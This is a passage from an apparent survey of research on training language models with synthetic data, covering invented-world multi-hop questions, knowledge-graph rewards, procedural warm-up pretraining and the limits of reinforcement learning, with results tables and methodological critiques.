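Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used RL on generated text instead of explicit graphs. A *multi-hop* question is one that requires several linked facts. Their main training set came from PhantomWiki, a program that invents a small world of people and writes a short article about each one. Part of such a world might read:

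Ada Moss enjoys birdwatching. Her friend is Ben Cole. Ben Cole's sister is Cara Cole. Cara Cole's son is Dan Cole.

The model might then have to name the son of the sister of the friend of the person who enjoys birdwatching. A logic program can find the answer, Dan Cole, by following the relations. Each world in the experiment had 25 people, and the model received all 25 articles with every question. The hardest questions required information from nine of them.

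Three other training sets had no articles. GSM-∞ contains arithmetic word problems with 2 to 20 operations. In another set, each problem describes a family tree, and the model has to work out how two of its members are related. The last contains puzzles in which some people always lie, and the model has to identify the liars.

Kabra and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each set, using 10,000 questions per set and GRPO with an outcome reward. They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five multi-hop datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds-RM. Each prompt mixed the paragraphs needed to answer with irrelevant ones. CofCA alters the facts in familiar questions so that remembering the original answer doesn't help.

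The scores are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that shares no words with the correct one scores 0.

All four training sets raised the small models' scores on all five tests, so no single test could have produced the result. For Qwen3-0.6B, training on PhantomWiki raised the scores by 56% to 131% in relative terms. The model started at 0.36 on HotpotQA, 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue, so its scores rose by at least 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 respectively.

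Arithmetic gave smaller gains. The next table also shows what happened when Kabra and colleagues used SFT on the worked solutions that GSM-∞ supplies:

| Model | Training | Accuracy on GSM-∞ | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SFT | 77.4% | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RL | 64.5% | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 77.4% | 0.576 |
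| Qwen3-1.7B | RL | 85.3% | 0.666 |

SFT improved the 0.6B model's arithmetic more than RL did, but it raised the model's HotpotQA score much less. It slightly lowered the 1.7B model's HotpotQA score. The solutions supplied for SFT all follow one rigid template, which gives each quantity a letter and then substitutes numbers. As with the fixed Sokoban commands, a model can learn such a template without learning anything more general. The comparison does not show how SFT on varied, naturally worded solutions would have done.

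### Did the models only learn to format their answers?

A model can fail a test by putting its answer in the wrong place. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained copies of the models with a reward only for enclosing an answer in the required markers, whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
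| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B improved greatly even when it was trained without any reward for correct answers, so better formatting probably accounts for much of its gain from the generated questions. Qwen3-0.6B gained almost nothing from training without that reward, which makes its 56% to 131% improvement from the generated questions much more convincing.

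Kabra and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B in the same group, but its case is less clear. The format reward raised its HotpotQA score to 0.64, and arithmetic training raised it to 0.67. The format score has a standard error of about 0.02, so formatting could account for most of the gain from arithmetic training.

Brevity is another possible explanation. If the right answer is "Hey Jude" and the model writes "song was Hey Jude", its F1 score is 0.67 instead of 1. The format reward depended on the markers, not on the length of the answer between them, so this control does not rule out that the models learned to be concise.

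The models' reasoning suggests that they learned more than how to answer briefly. MuSiQue and CofCA break each question into smaller ones with known answers, and Kabra and colleagues searched the reasoning for those answers. As training on PhantomWiki or GSM-∞ progressed, a growing share of Qwen3-0.6B's replies contained them, although the reward didn't depend on the reasoning. Mentioning an intermediate answer doesn't prove that the model used it, but learning only to answer briefly wouldn't explain why the model mentioned more of them.

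Training also improved answers to questions about new invented worlds and to questions with more steps than any in training. The models could not have memorised those answers. For most of the models, scores on the real questions kept rising as the models saw more generated ones.

Two results limit the case for generated data. Training on 10,000 real questions worked better than training on 10,000 generated ones, especially when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The gains were also less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which started from higher scores. Memory limits had reduced their GRPO groups from the usual 16 replies per question to eight for the 4B model and four for the 7B model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of group size.

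### Searching an invented encyclopedia

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found large gains for a 7B model on a different task, in which the model had to search for the articles instead of getting them all in the prompt. The researchers invented a world of 1,000 people and trained models on about 55,000 questions about it, with up to seven steps each. For comparison, they trained other copies on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia.

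The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for one training run of Qwen2.5-7B on each kind of data.

| Test | Before training | Invented world | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds-RM | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

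Some of these gains must come from learning to use the search tool, which both kinds of training would teach, so the difference between the last two columns is more informative. Training on real questions worked better on the first three tests, which use the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training data. Training on the invented world worked better on FRAMES and SynthWorlds-SM.

SynthWorlds-SM has the same questions as SynthWorlds-RM, but with invented names and facts, so models can't answer from memory. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher on the version with real names. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and disappeared after training on the invented world. Training on real questions had apparently encouraged the model to rely on remembered facts. However, on newer tests, invented data gave better results than real data only for the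 two Qwen models. For Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, real data was still better on average.

One version of the invented world's training set also allowed a shortcut. Its questions included extra details, such as a person's occupation or date of birth. These details were rare enough that the model could find the right article by searching for the whole question, so it stopped breaking questions into steps.

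The habit carried over to real questions, such as one asking which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained with extra details submitted the whole question as a search, tried several close variants and answered incorrectly. A copy trained on plain chains of relations first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and found "Hey Jude".

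### Why invented documents might work where edge lists did not

The 2025 graph study and the first PhantomWiki study differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kabra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Lists of nodes and edges in simple sentences | Articles, word problems or puzzles |
| Training questions | 1,000, repeated eight times in RL | 10,000, each used once |
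| Models | 7 and 8 billion parameters | Mostly 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Real tests | Planning, and questions that often depend on remembered facts | Questions with the necessary facts in the prompt |
| Score | Mostly accuracy | Word overlap |

The transfer might come from training on documents rather than edge lists. In an edge list, every item is a relation written in the same form. In an article, the model has to find the relevant sentence among others about jobs and hobbies, then carry a name over to the next article, as HotpotQA also requires.

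But documents can't be the whole explanation, because arithmetic problems and puzzles about liars also improved the scores on all five tests. Like PhantomWiki, those problems require the model to take an intermediate result from one statement and use it in another. Shortest-path problems require that too, so this requirement doesn't explain the difference either.

The choice of tests may matter more. A model that gets better at combining facts will answer more questions correctly when the prompt contains all the necessary facts, but better reasoning won't help with a StrategyQA question that depends on a fact the model never learned. Zhang and colleagues accept that missing knowledge may partly explain their results. The smaller models in the other study also had more room to improve and were trained on ten times as many different questions.

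These explanations are conjectures, because neither study varied one factor at a time. To test them directly, one could write the same invented worlds both as articles and as edge lists, train a copy of the same model on each version with the same questions, and test both copies on HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

Other work from 2026 suggests that transfer occurs but is usually modest. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used RL to train a model on generated logic problems, then tested it on ordinary benchmarks. After about 100 training steps, its average score had risen 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points from a baseline of 49.4%, with larger gains from richer forms of logic. Neither SFT nor RL with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced the gains, so formatting is unlikely to explain them.

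*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is closer to the graph studies. After RL on tree and graph problems, models improved only modestly on the same kinds of problem written as stories about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports better results on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks after training on generated problems that gradually became harder. It compares this with training that lacked the gradual increase, so the result mainly supports ordering the problems by difficulty. Several of the benchmarks, such as ProofWriter, are also generated logic puzzles, which are a less demanding test of transfer than questions people wrote.

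### Rewards from the paths of a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as pairs of things joined by a named relation, such as "etoposide – may treat – Ewing's sarcoma". A program can follow several of these links to form a path, and a language model can turn the path into a question in ordinary prose. The question does not spell out the path, but the verifier can still use it to score the reasoning.

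Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with a medical knowledge graph. They generated 24,660 multiple-choice questions about patients, using paths of one to three links. They used 19,660 for SFT on worked solutions and the other 5,000 for GRPO. Their reward adds a score for the answer to one for the path:

- A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1.
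- If the reasoning mentions a share c of the terms on the path, it earns 1.2c, plus 0.3 if it mentions at least two of them.

Suppose the path has four terms. A correct reply that mentions three of them scores 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.3. A wrong reply that mentions all four scores −1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while a correct one that mentions none scores 0.1. Training on these last two replies would favour the wrong answer. The score also depends on which words appear, not on how the reply relates them, so a reply could say that a drug causes the disease it treats and still get the full score for the path.

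On 3,675 new questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 83.6% after both stages, compared with 76.0% after SFT on all the training questions. On paths longer than any in training, the difference was 7.5 points for questions with four links and 11.1 points for questions with five. The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models at the time, on the questions with the longest paths.

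This is transfer to longer questions, not to a new source of text. The test questions came from the same knowledge graph and process as the training questions, and most shared at least one link with a training question. The number of links is also a poor measure of difficulty here, because the model scored highest, 89.3%, on questions with five links.

To see how much the path reward contributed, Kansal and Jha trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards after SFT:

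| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No RL | 70.9% |
| Answer only, +1 or 0 | 79.5% |
| Answer only, +0.1 or −1 | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Answer (+1 or 0) and path | 68.0% |
| Answer (+0.1 or −1) and path | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer alone. The path reward added 2.7 points in the best combination, but that gain is uncertain. Because GRPO rescales scores within each group, the two answer-only rewards give identical advantages, and their results are almost the same. When the path reward is added, the two combinations differ only in the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers, which is 1.1 in one and 1 in the other. That small change seems unlikely to explain the 14-point difference between their results. If much of that difference is variation between training runs, the 2.7-point gain could be too. When the researchers skipped SFT, the path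 reward gave lower accuracy than the answer-only reward with 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 questions.

A later design removes the incentive to give a wrong answer with the right vocabulary. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 plus up to 0.8 for matching the path, and a wrong answer scores −1 even if it matches the path.

*KG-Hopper* (2026) rewards a model each time it queries a knowledge graph while reasoning, as well as for its format, reasoning and final answer. The query reward discourages the model from relying on memory, but it could also teach the model to make unnecessary queries unless the other rewards outweigh it.

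## Structured data in pretraining

Most of the training described so far, including that in CLEANMOL, G1 and the PhantomWiki experiments, started from language models that had already learned from a great deal of text. Some researchers introduce structured data earlier, during *pretraining*, when the network's parameters are still random or nearly so and it is first learning to predict text.

In this kind of training, a simple program generates sequences of symbols and the model learns to predict each next symbol. It needs no verifier or reward. Suppose the program generates six-symbol sequences of nested brackets of three kinds, and one begins `([{`. Three brackets are open and three places remain, so the rest must be `}])`. A model that has learned to close brackets here, but not which kind comes next, gives each kind a probability of 1/3. Its loss is 1.10 on each remaining symbol, or 3.30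 in total. A model that tracks the order in which the brackets opened can reach a loss of 0. To do this, it has to connect symbols that may be far apart, like the two ends of a ring in a SMILES string.

Nested bracket sequences are called Dyck languages. In a variant called shuffle Dyck, brackets may cross, as in `([{])}`, as long as each one eventually closes. Other programs write an input followed by a continuation that the input fully determines:

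| Task | Input | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Set (drop repeats) | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
| Union (merge two lists, drop repeats) | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Stack (list what remains, newest first) | add 1, add 2, add 3, remove the newest | 2 1 |

### Formal languages before natural language

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining a model could get from simple synthetic tasks. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on generated data, then fine-tuned it on six practical tasks, including summarising news and predicting the precursors of a molecule. They set the score of a model with no pretraining at 0% and that of a model pretrained on web text at 100%. The best synthetic task, LIME, which involves substituting symbols according to rules, reached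 67%. Removing repeated symbols from the input reached 65%, and copying the input reached 46%.

Much of this benefit did not depend on what the model had learned about sequences. When Wu and colleagues filled a new network with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained parameters, it still reached 39%. Ordinary text was also a better use of computing time. Training on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps led to a score of 77%, compared with 65% for the same number of steps on the task of dropping repeats.

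Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got a more favourable result by training models on brackets before ordinary text rather than instead of it. They expected a formal language to help if it had nested dependencies, as sentences do, and if a transformer (the standard design for language models) could learn its rule well enough to handle longer strings. Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions and worked best. Copying, which has no nesting, did not help, and random strings did harm. Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of shuffle Dyck, but not its rule, did worse than shuffle Dyck itself.

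A 1-billion-parameter model trained first on shuffle Dyck bracket sequences and then on text needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that another model reached with 1.63 billion tokens of text, or 33% fewer. In a smaller model, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model did better on grammar with only these heads than with a random half, so it had reused them.

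### *Procedural Pretraining*

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried more kinds of program and tested the effect on code and mathematics as well as text. They began with tiny networks. In one test, the network was given a list of 30 markers, each with a value, and then had to give the value of one marker. Training on nested brackets first raised accuracy from 11% to 98%.

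Shuffling the symbols within the best warm-up sequences for each test removed most of the benefit. Some warm-ups also hurt performance. The stack task raised accuracy on the marker test to 55% but lowered sorting accuracy from 83% to 21%.

The main experiments used models with about 124 million parameters. Starting with about 2 million generated tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the ordinary data, improved prediction of web text, code and informal mathematics (school-style questions in words and symbols). Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary data the models needed to match training without a warm-up:

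| Ordinary data | Full amount | Share needed after warm-up | Generated tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 655 million tokens | 55% | 2.1 million |
| Code with comments (CodeParrot) | 1 billion | 67% | 2.1 million |
| Informal mathematics (DeepMind-Math) | 1.6 billion | 86% | 10.4 million |

A 1.3-billion-parameter model also benefited. Its *perplexity*, e raised to the power of the average loss, fell from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. It matched the ordinary model using only 66% of the web text or 75% of the code. These savings required 82 million generated tokens, equal to about 1.2% of the web text or 0.8% of the code. The figure of 0.1% to 0.3% therefore does not apply to the savings in the largest model.

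Gains on practical tests were small. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 27.6% to 28.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

The researchers tested which layers produced the benefit by keeping either the attention layers or the *MLP layers* from the warm-up and resetting the other type to random values. MLP layers process each position in a sequence separately, unlike attention layers. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for code without comments. Keeping only the MLP layers worked best for ordinary language, where the model needed 42% of the web text, compared with 55% when it kept everything. Commented code and informal mathematics, which mix language with formal structure, did best with both.

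The result for language is surprising, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain it. Researchers often think of MLP layers as where a model stores facts, but lists of sorted numbers contain no facts about the world.

### Mixing many kinds of problem into training

Two papers called *Reasoning Core* use a much broader range of problems and mix them with ordinary text throughout training. In the first, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) generated problems in planning, logic, grammar, causal reasoning and equations. They trained a 56-million-parameter model from scratch on 500 million tokens of text plus 0 to 500 million tokens of problems. They also added problems to the instruction tuning of a 68-million-parameter model.

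The generated problems lowered the loss on answers to a collection of reasoning tests, and slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text. The best results came from adding 250 million tokens of generated problems, which made up a third of the training data. However, the models with generated problems trained for longer. Lacombe and colleagues did not compare them with models given the same amount of extra text, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

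The second paper fixes this. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, expanded the collection to 50 generators and kept the number of training updates the same in every comparison. They started from models that were already pretrained, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, so their experiment tests continued training rather than the first stage. Generated problems replaced 20% of a mixture of web text and instructions. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over five runs:

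| Problems added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH, algorithmic tasks | MMLU, non-formal subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Tasks from *Procedural Pretraining* | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

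Reasoning Core's only large gain was on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. DROP scores answers by their word overlap with the reference answer, so part of the gain could come from learning to answer briefly. But the tasks from *Procedural Pretraining* also have short answers, and they lowered the score. This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues, who used these tasks before ordinary text rather than after it.

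### Which generators helped

To compare individual generators, Sileo and colleagues added one task at a time to short training runs. Their most detailed analysis covers 95 tasks from Reasoning Gym:

- **Most helpful:** tasks that the model learned partly but not completely tended to improve reasoning most, though their advantage over fully mastered tasks was uncertain.
- **Little effect:** tasks on which the model made little progress generally did little for reasoning. After training, a 360-million-parameter model still scored 5% or less on 45 of the 95, and it never managed to count primes.
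- **Harmful:** grid and board puzzles tended to do harm. Long prompts went with worse prediction of ordinary text, which explains most of these puzzles' effect on text. Tasks that asked for a short decision could still help reasoning, but those that required the model to write out the whole board tended to hurt both. Sudoku and futoshiki, a similar number puzzle, did poorly on reasoning even after allowing for length.

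For shortest paths, Sileo and colleagues found that correct worked solutions, which wrote out every step of breadth-first search or Dijkstra's algorithm, helped less than the answer alone, even with equal training budgets. This seems to conflict with the benefit of worked solutions in Sokoban and in MolBasic's counting tasks, but Sileo and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text and the answers to other questions. A model trained on worked solutions might do better when it can write out its own steps.

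The researchers confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One scorer gave full marks to any non-empty answer. SynLogic's futoshiki generator chose each "greater than" or "less than" sign at random, without looking at the solution. With four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the time.

### Faster learning or better use of structure?

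A warm-up could help just by giving the network's parameters more convenient sizes, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues tested this in their tiny networks by shuffling the trained parameters within each layer. Accuracy on the marker test fell from 99% to 17%, so the arrangement of the parameters mattered for that test. Accuracy at sorting fell only from 99% to 94%, still above the 83% without a warm-up. They did not report this test for the larger models trained on text.

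Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that, in one case, the parameters' starting values explained the whole gain from a warm-up on structured data. They repeated an experiment from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), in which the model first learns to predict grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule. This warm-up improved perplexity by 5.4%. Choosing smaller starting values for the parameters that represent tokens improved the model without the warm-up by 9.0%, and adding the warm-up then made no difference.

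The best evidence for a more specific effect comes from Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They gave models with 135 and 360 million parameters a warm-up on the stack task, equal to about 1% of their pretraining data, then trained them on ordinary text and on one of three multi-hop datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue). The smaller model's F1 score on MuSiQue rose by 3.9 points, although its prediction of ordinary text did not improve. The gains appeared on questions where each step depends on the last, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts.

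A small change to the warm-up, from stacks to queues, removed the benefit. A stack removes its newest item and a queue removes its oldest, so after the instructions "add A, add B, remove one, add C", a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. Models that began with queues did worse on the multi-hop questions than models with no warm-up, though they predicted text about equally well.

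The stack task seems to have taught the model something useful for following a chain of facts, since a general head start would not explain this pattern. But this is only partial evidence of structural understanding, because the multi-hop tests scored final answers and did not check whether the model could identify the facts it had used.

### Tests at larger scale

Early gains may disappear with longer training. Jiang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about five tokens of web text per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is about 20. Stern and colleagues trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, or about 57 per parameter. Training on brackets or cellular automata did not improve its prediction of text when total compute was the same.

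In their smaller experiments, even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text worked better than using some of the compute on generated data. A warm-up helped when it was added to a small, fixed amount of text, but with good starting values this benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens. They did not test the sorting, set and union tasks that Jiang and colleagues used for their main results.

Results also vary between runs. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested bracket warm-ups for six European languages, with three runs of each setup. Among the smallest models, seven of the eight English setups improved in every run, but only 13 of the 40 setups in other languages did.

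The largest test is more encouraging. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. A warm-up on shuffle Dyck bracket sequences raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 points at 7 billion. In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without this warm-up scored 62.0 after 84 billion. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text had little effect, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the gain.

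This does not necessarily contradict Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured text prediction rather than benchmark scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values, so better values might also shrink their gains. Most of their results come from single runs. Leading models also train on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times more than the longest run here.

They also disagree with Hu and colleagues about what models learn from brackets. The warm-up did not reliably improve the models' grammar, but it made them better at retrieving words from earlier in a passage. Cellular automata, which have no nested grammar, helped nearly as much as brackets.

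The set task, one of the best in *Procedural Pretraining*, lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that dropping repeats requires tracking only which symbols have appeared, not their positions. The length of the warm-up may also matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion tokens, while Jiang and colleagues used about 2 million in their main experiments and found that too much training on the set task made it less useful for learning text.

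## Which tasks, what difficulty and which starting model

Studies of transfer often disagree because they train different models on different problems. A few experiments come closer to isolating the cause by changing one condition at a time, such as the task family, the number of task types, the task difficulty or the starting model.

### From one family of tasks to another

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one family of generated tasks at a time and tested each trained model on other families. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they reported no result.

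| Tested on | Before training | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
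| ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on algorithms more than doubled the algebra score. Training on games raised it by 21.8 points (last column), even though the model soon stopped improving at the games themselves. This gain is harder to explain, because games seem unlikely to have taught the model algebra. The training may have brought out algebra skills it already had, or taught it to put its answers where the verifier checks for them.

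Transfer to ordinary mathematics depended heavily on the starting model. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised Qwen's MATH score from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's only from 45.1% to 46.2%, even though Llama was trained for more steps. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error.

### More kinds of task

He et al. tested whether training on a variety of tasks helps. Training on their 418 generated tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BBEH, a benchmark of 23 kinds of very hard reasoning problem, from 11.2% to 14.3%. That is a relative gain of 27%, but always giving the most common answer to each kind of problem would score 13.1%.

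The 14% gain described earlier was on BBH, an easier benchmark that tests similar skills, where the score rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. The original model scored 70.4% when the prompt included three worked examples, so about half of the gain was available without training. BBH was also not a fully independent test, because a language model had suggested many of the training topics after reading sample problems from it.

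To separate variety from quantity, He and colleagues kept the total at about 16,000 problems and changed the number of kinds:

| Kinds of task | Problems of each kind | Score on BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |

Training on 25 kinds of task worked slightly better than training on 100. The researchers picked the tasks at random, so the smaller set may have contained more useful ones by chance. Repeating the experiment with several random selections would show how much variety itself matters.

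### Joining tasks together

Another way to get variety is to combine existing tasks. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, introduced RACES, a program that feeds the output of one task into another. It can join any two tasks if the first produces the type of object that the second accepts. For example, it could start with the list 4, 1, 7, 4 and join three tasks:

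1. Sort the list and drop repeats, which gives 1, 4, 7.
2. Replace each number with the running total, which gives 1, 5, 12.
3. Add up the list, which gives 18.

Each task comes with code that computes its answer, so the program can also compute the answer to the whole chain. It can turn the chain into different kinds of problem. In one, the model must give every result in order, and its score is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake. A model that gets only the second list wrong earns 1/3, even though its final answer, 18, is correct.

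In another kind of problem, the model sees the first list, the final answer and the shuffled tasks, and has to put the tasks in the right order. Taking running totals before sorting would give 4, 5, 12, 16 and a final answer of 37, which doesn't match the one given. A harder version adds tasks that don't belong in the chain. Other problems in RACES put several unrelated tasks in one prompt.

Xiang and colleagues compared joined tasks with single tasks, using the same number of training problems. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic, following instructions and reading long documents. Before training, the model scored 49.2.

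| Training problems | Built from 50 tasks | Built from 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Joined tasks | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Fifty joined tasks thus did at least as well as 300 single ones. The difference is only 0.4 points, but it was 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.2 with 50 joined tasks and 48.8 with 300 single ones. The comparison somewhat favours joining, because a joined problem contains at least two tasks and so gives the model more practice.

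The experiment also showed that success in training does not reliably predict transfer. The Qwen3-4B model trained on single tasks earned higher rewards throughout training, but its benchmark average levelled off at about 50.5, while the model trained on joined tasks kept improving.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A model may score higher after RL because it learned a new method or because it more often uses one it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely.

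They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. In this invented example with two problems, RL raises pass@1 but lowers pass@128:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
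|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before RL than after.

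More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The original model also assigned a high probability to the RL model's solutions, although this check covered only two competition problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions outperformed the original at every number of attempts.

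Even if Yue and colleagues are right, RL is still useful. Someone who asks a question once benefits when the chance of a correct answer rises from 30% to 90%, whereas a correct answer somewhere among 128 attempts helps only if there is a way to recognise it.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Pretraining covers mathematics and programming heavily, which may leave RL little to add. Testing this requires knowing what a model was pretrained on, so *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models from scratch on generated arithmetic. The models had only 100 million parameters.

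The researchers' program first creates a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the edges show which quantities depend on which others. It then turns the graph into a story. A problem with two operations might read:

The zoo has 2 lions. It has 3 more bears than lions. It has twice as many owls as bears. How many owls does it have?

The same graph could become a story about teachers at a school. A reply counts as correct only if a program can match the final answer and every step to the graph, which rules out most lucky guesses.

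Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty, and measured pass@128:

| Operations in the test problem | Original model within 128 attempts | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, but no gain in pass@128 from any range |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after RL on 11 to 14 operations |
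| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after RL on 11 to 14 operations |

Zhang and colleagues found that RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. They conclude that RL adds ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are slightly beyond what the model can do reliably. Much harder problems don't work well, which makes sense because a group of entirely wrong answers provides no learning signal for GRPO.

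One recommendation is to choose problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within several, and to update the selection as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues tried something similar when training a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones whenever accuracy passed 70%. The model learned faster and ended up more accurate than one that practised on all lengths from the start.

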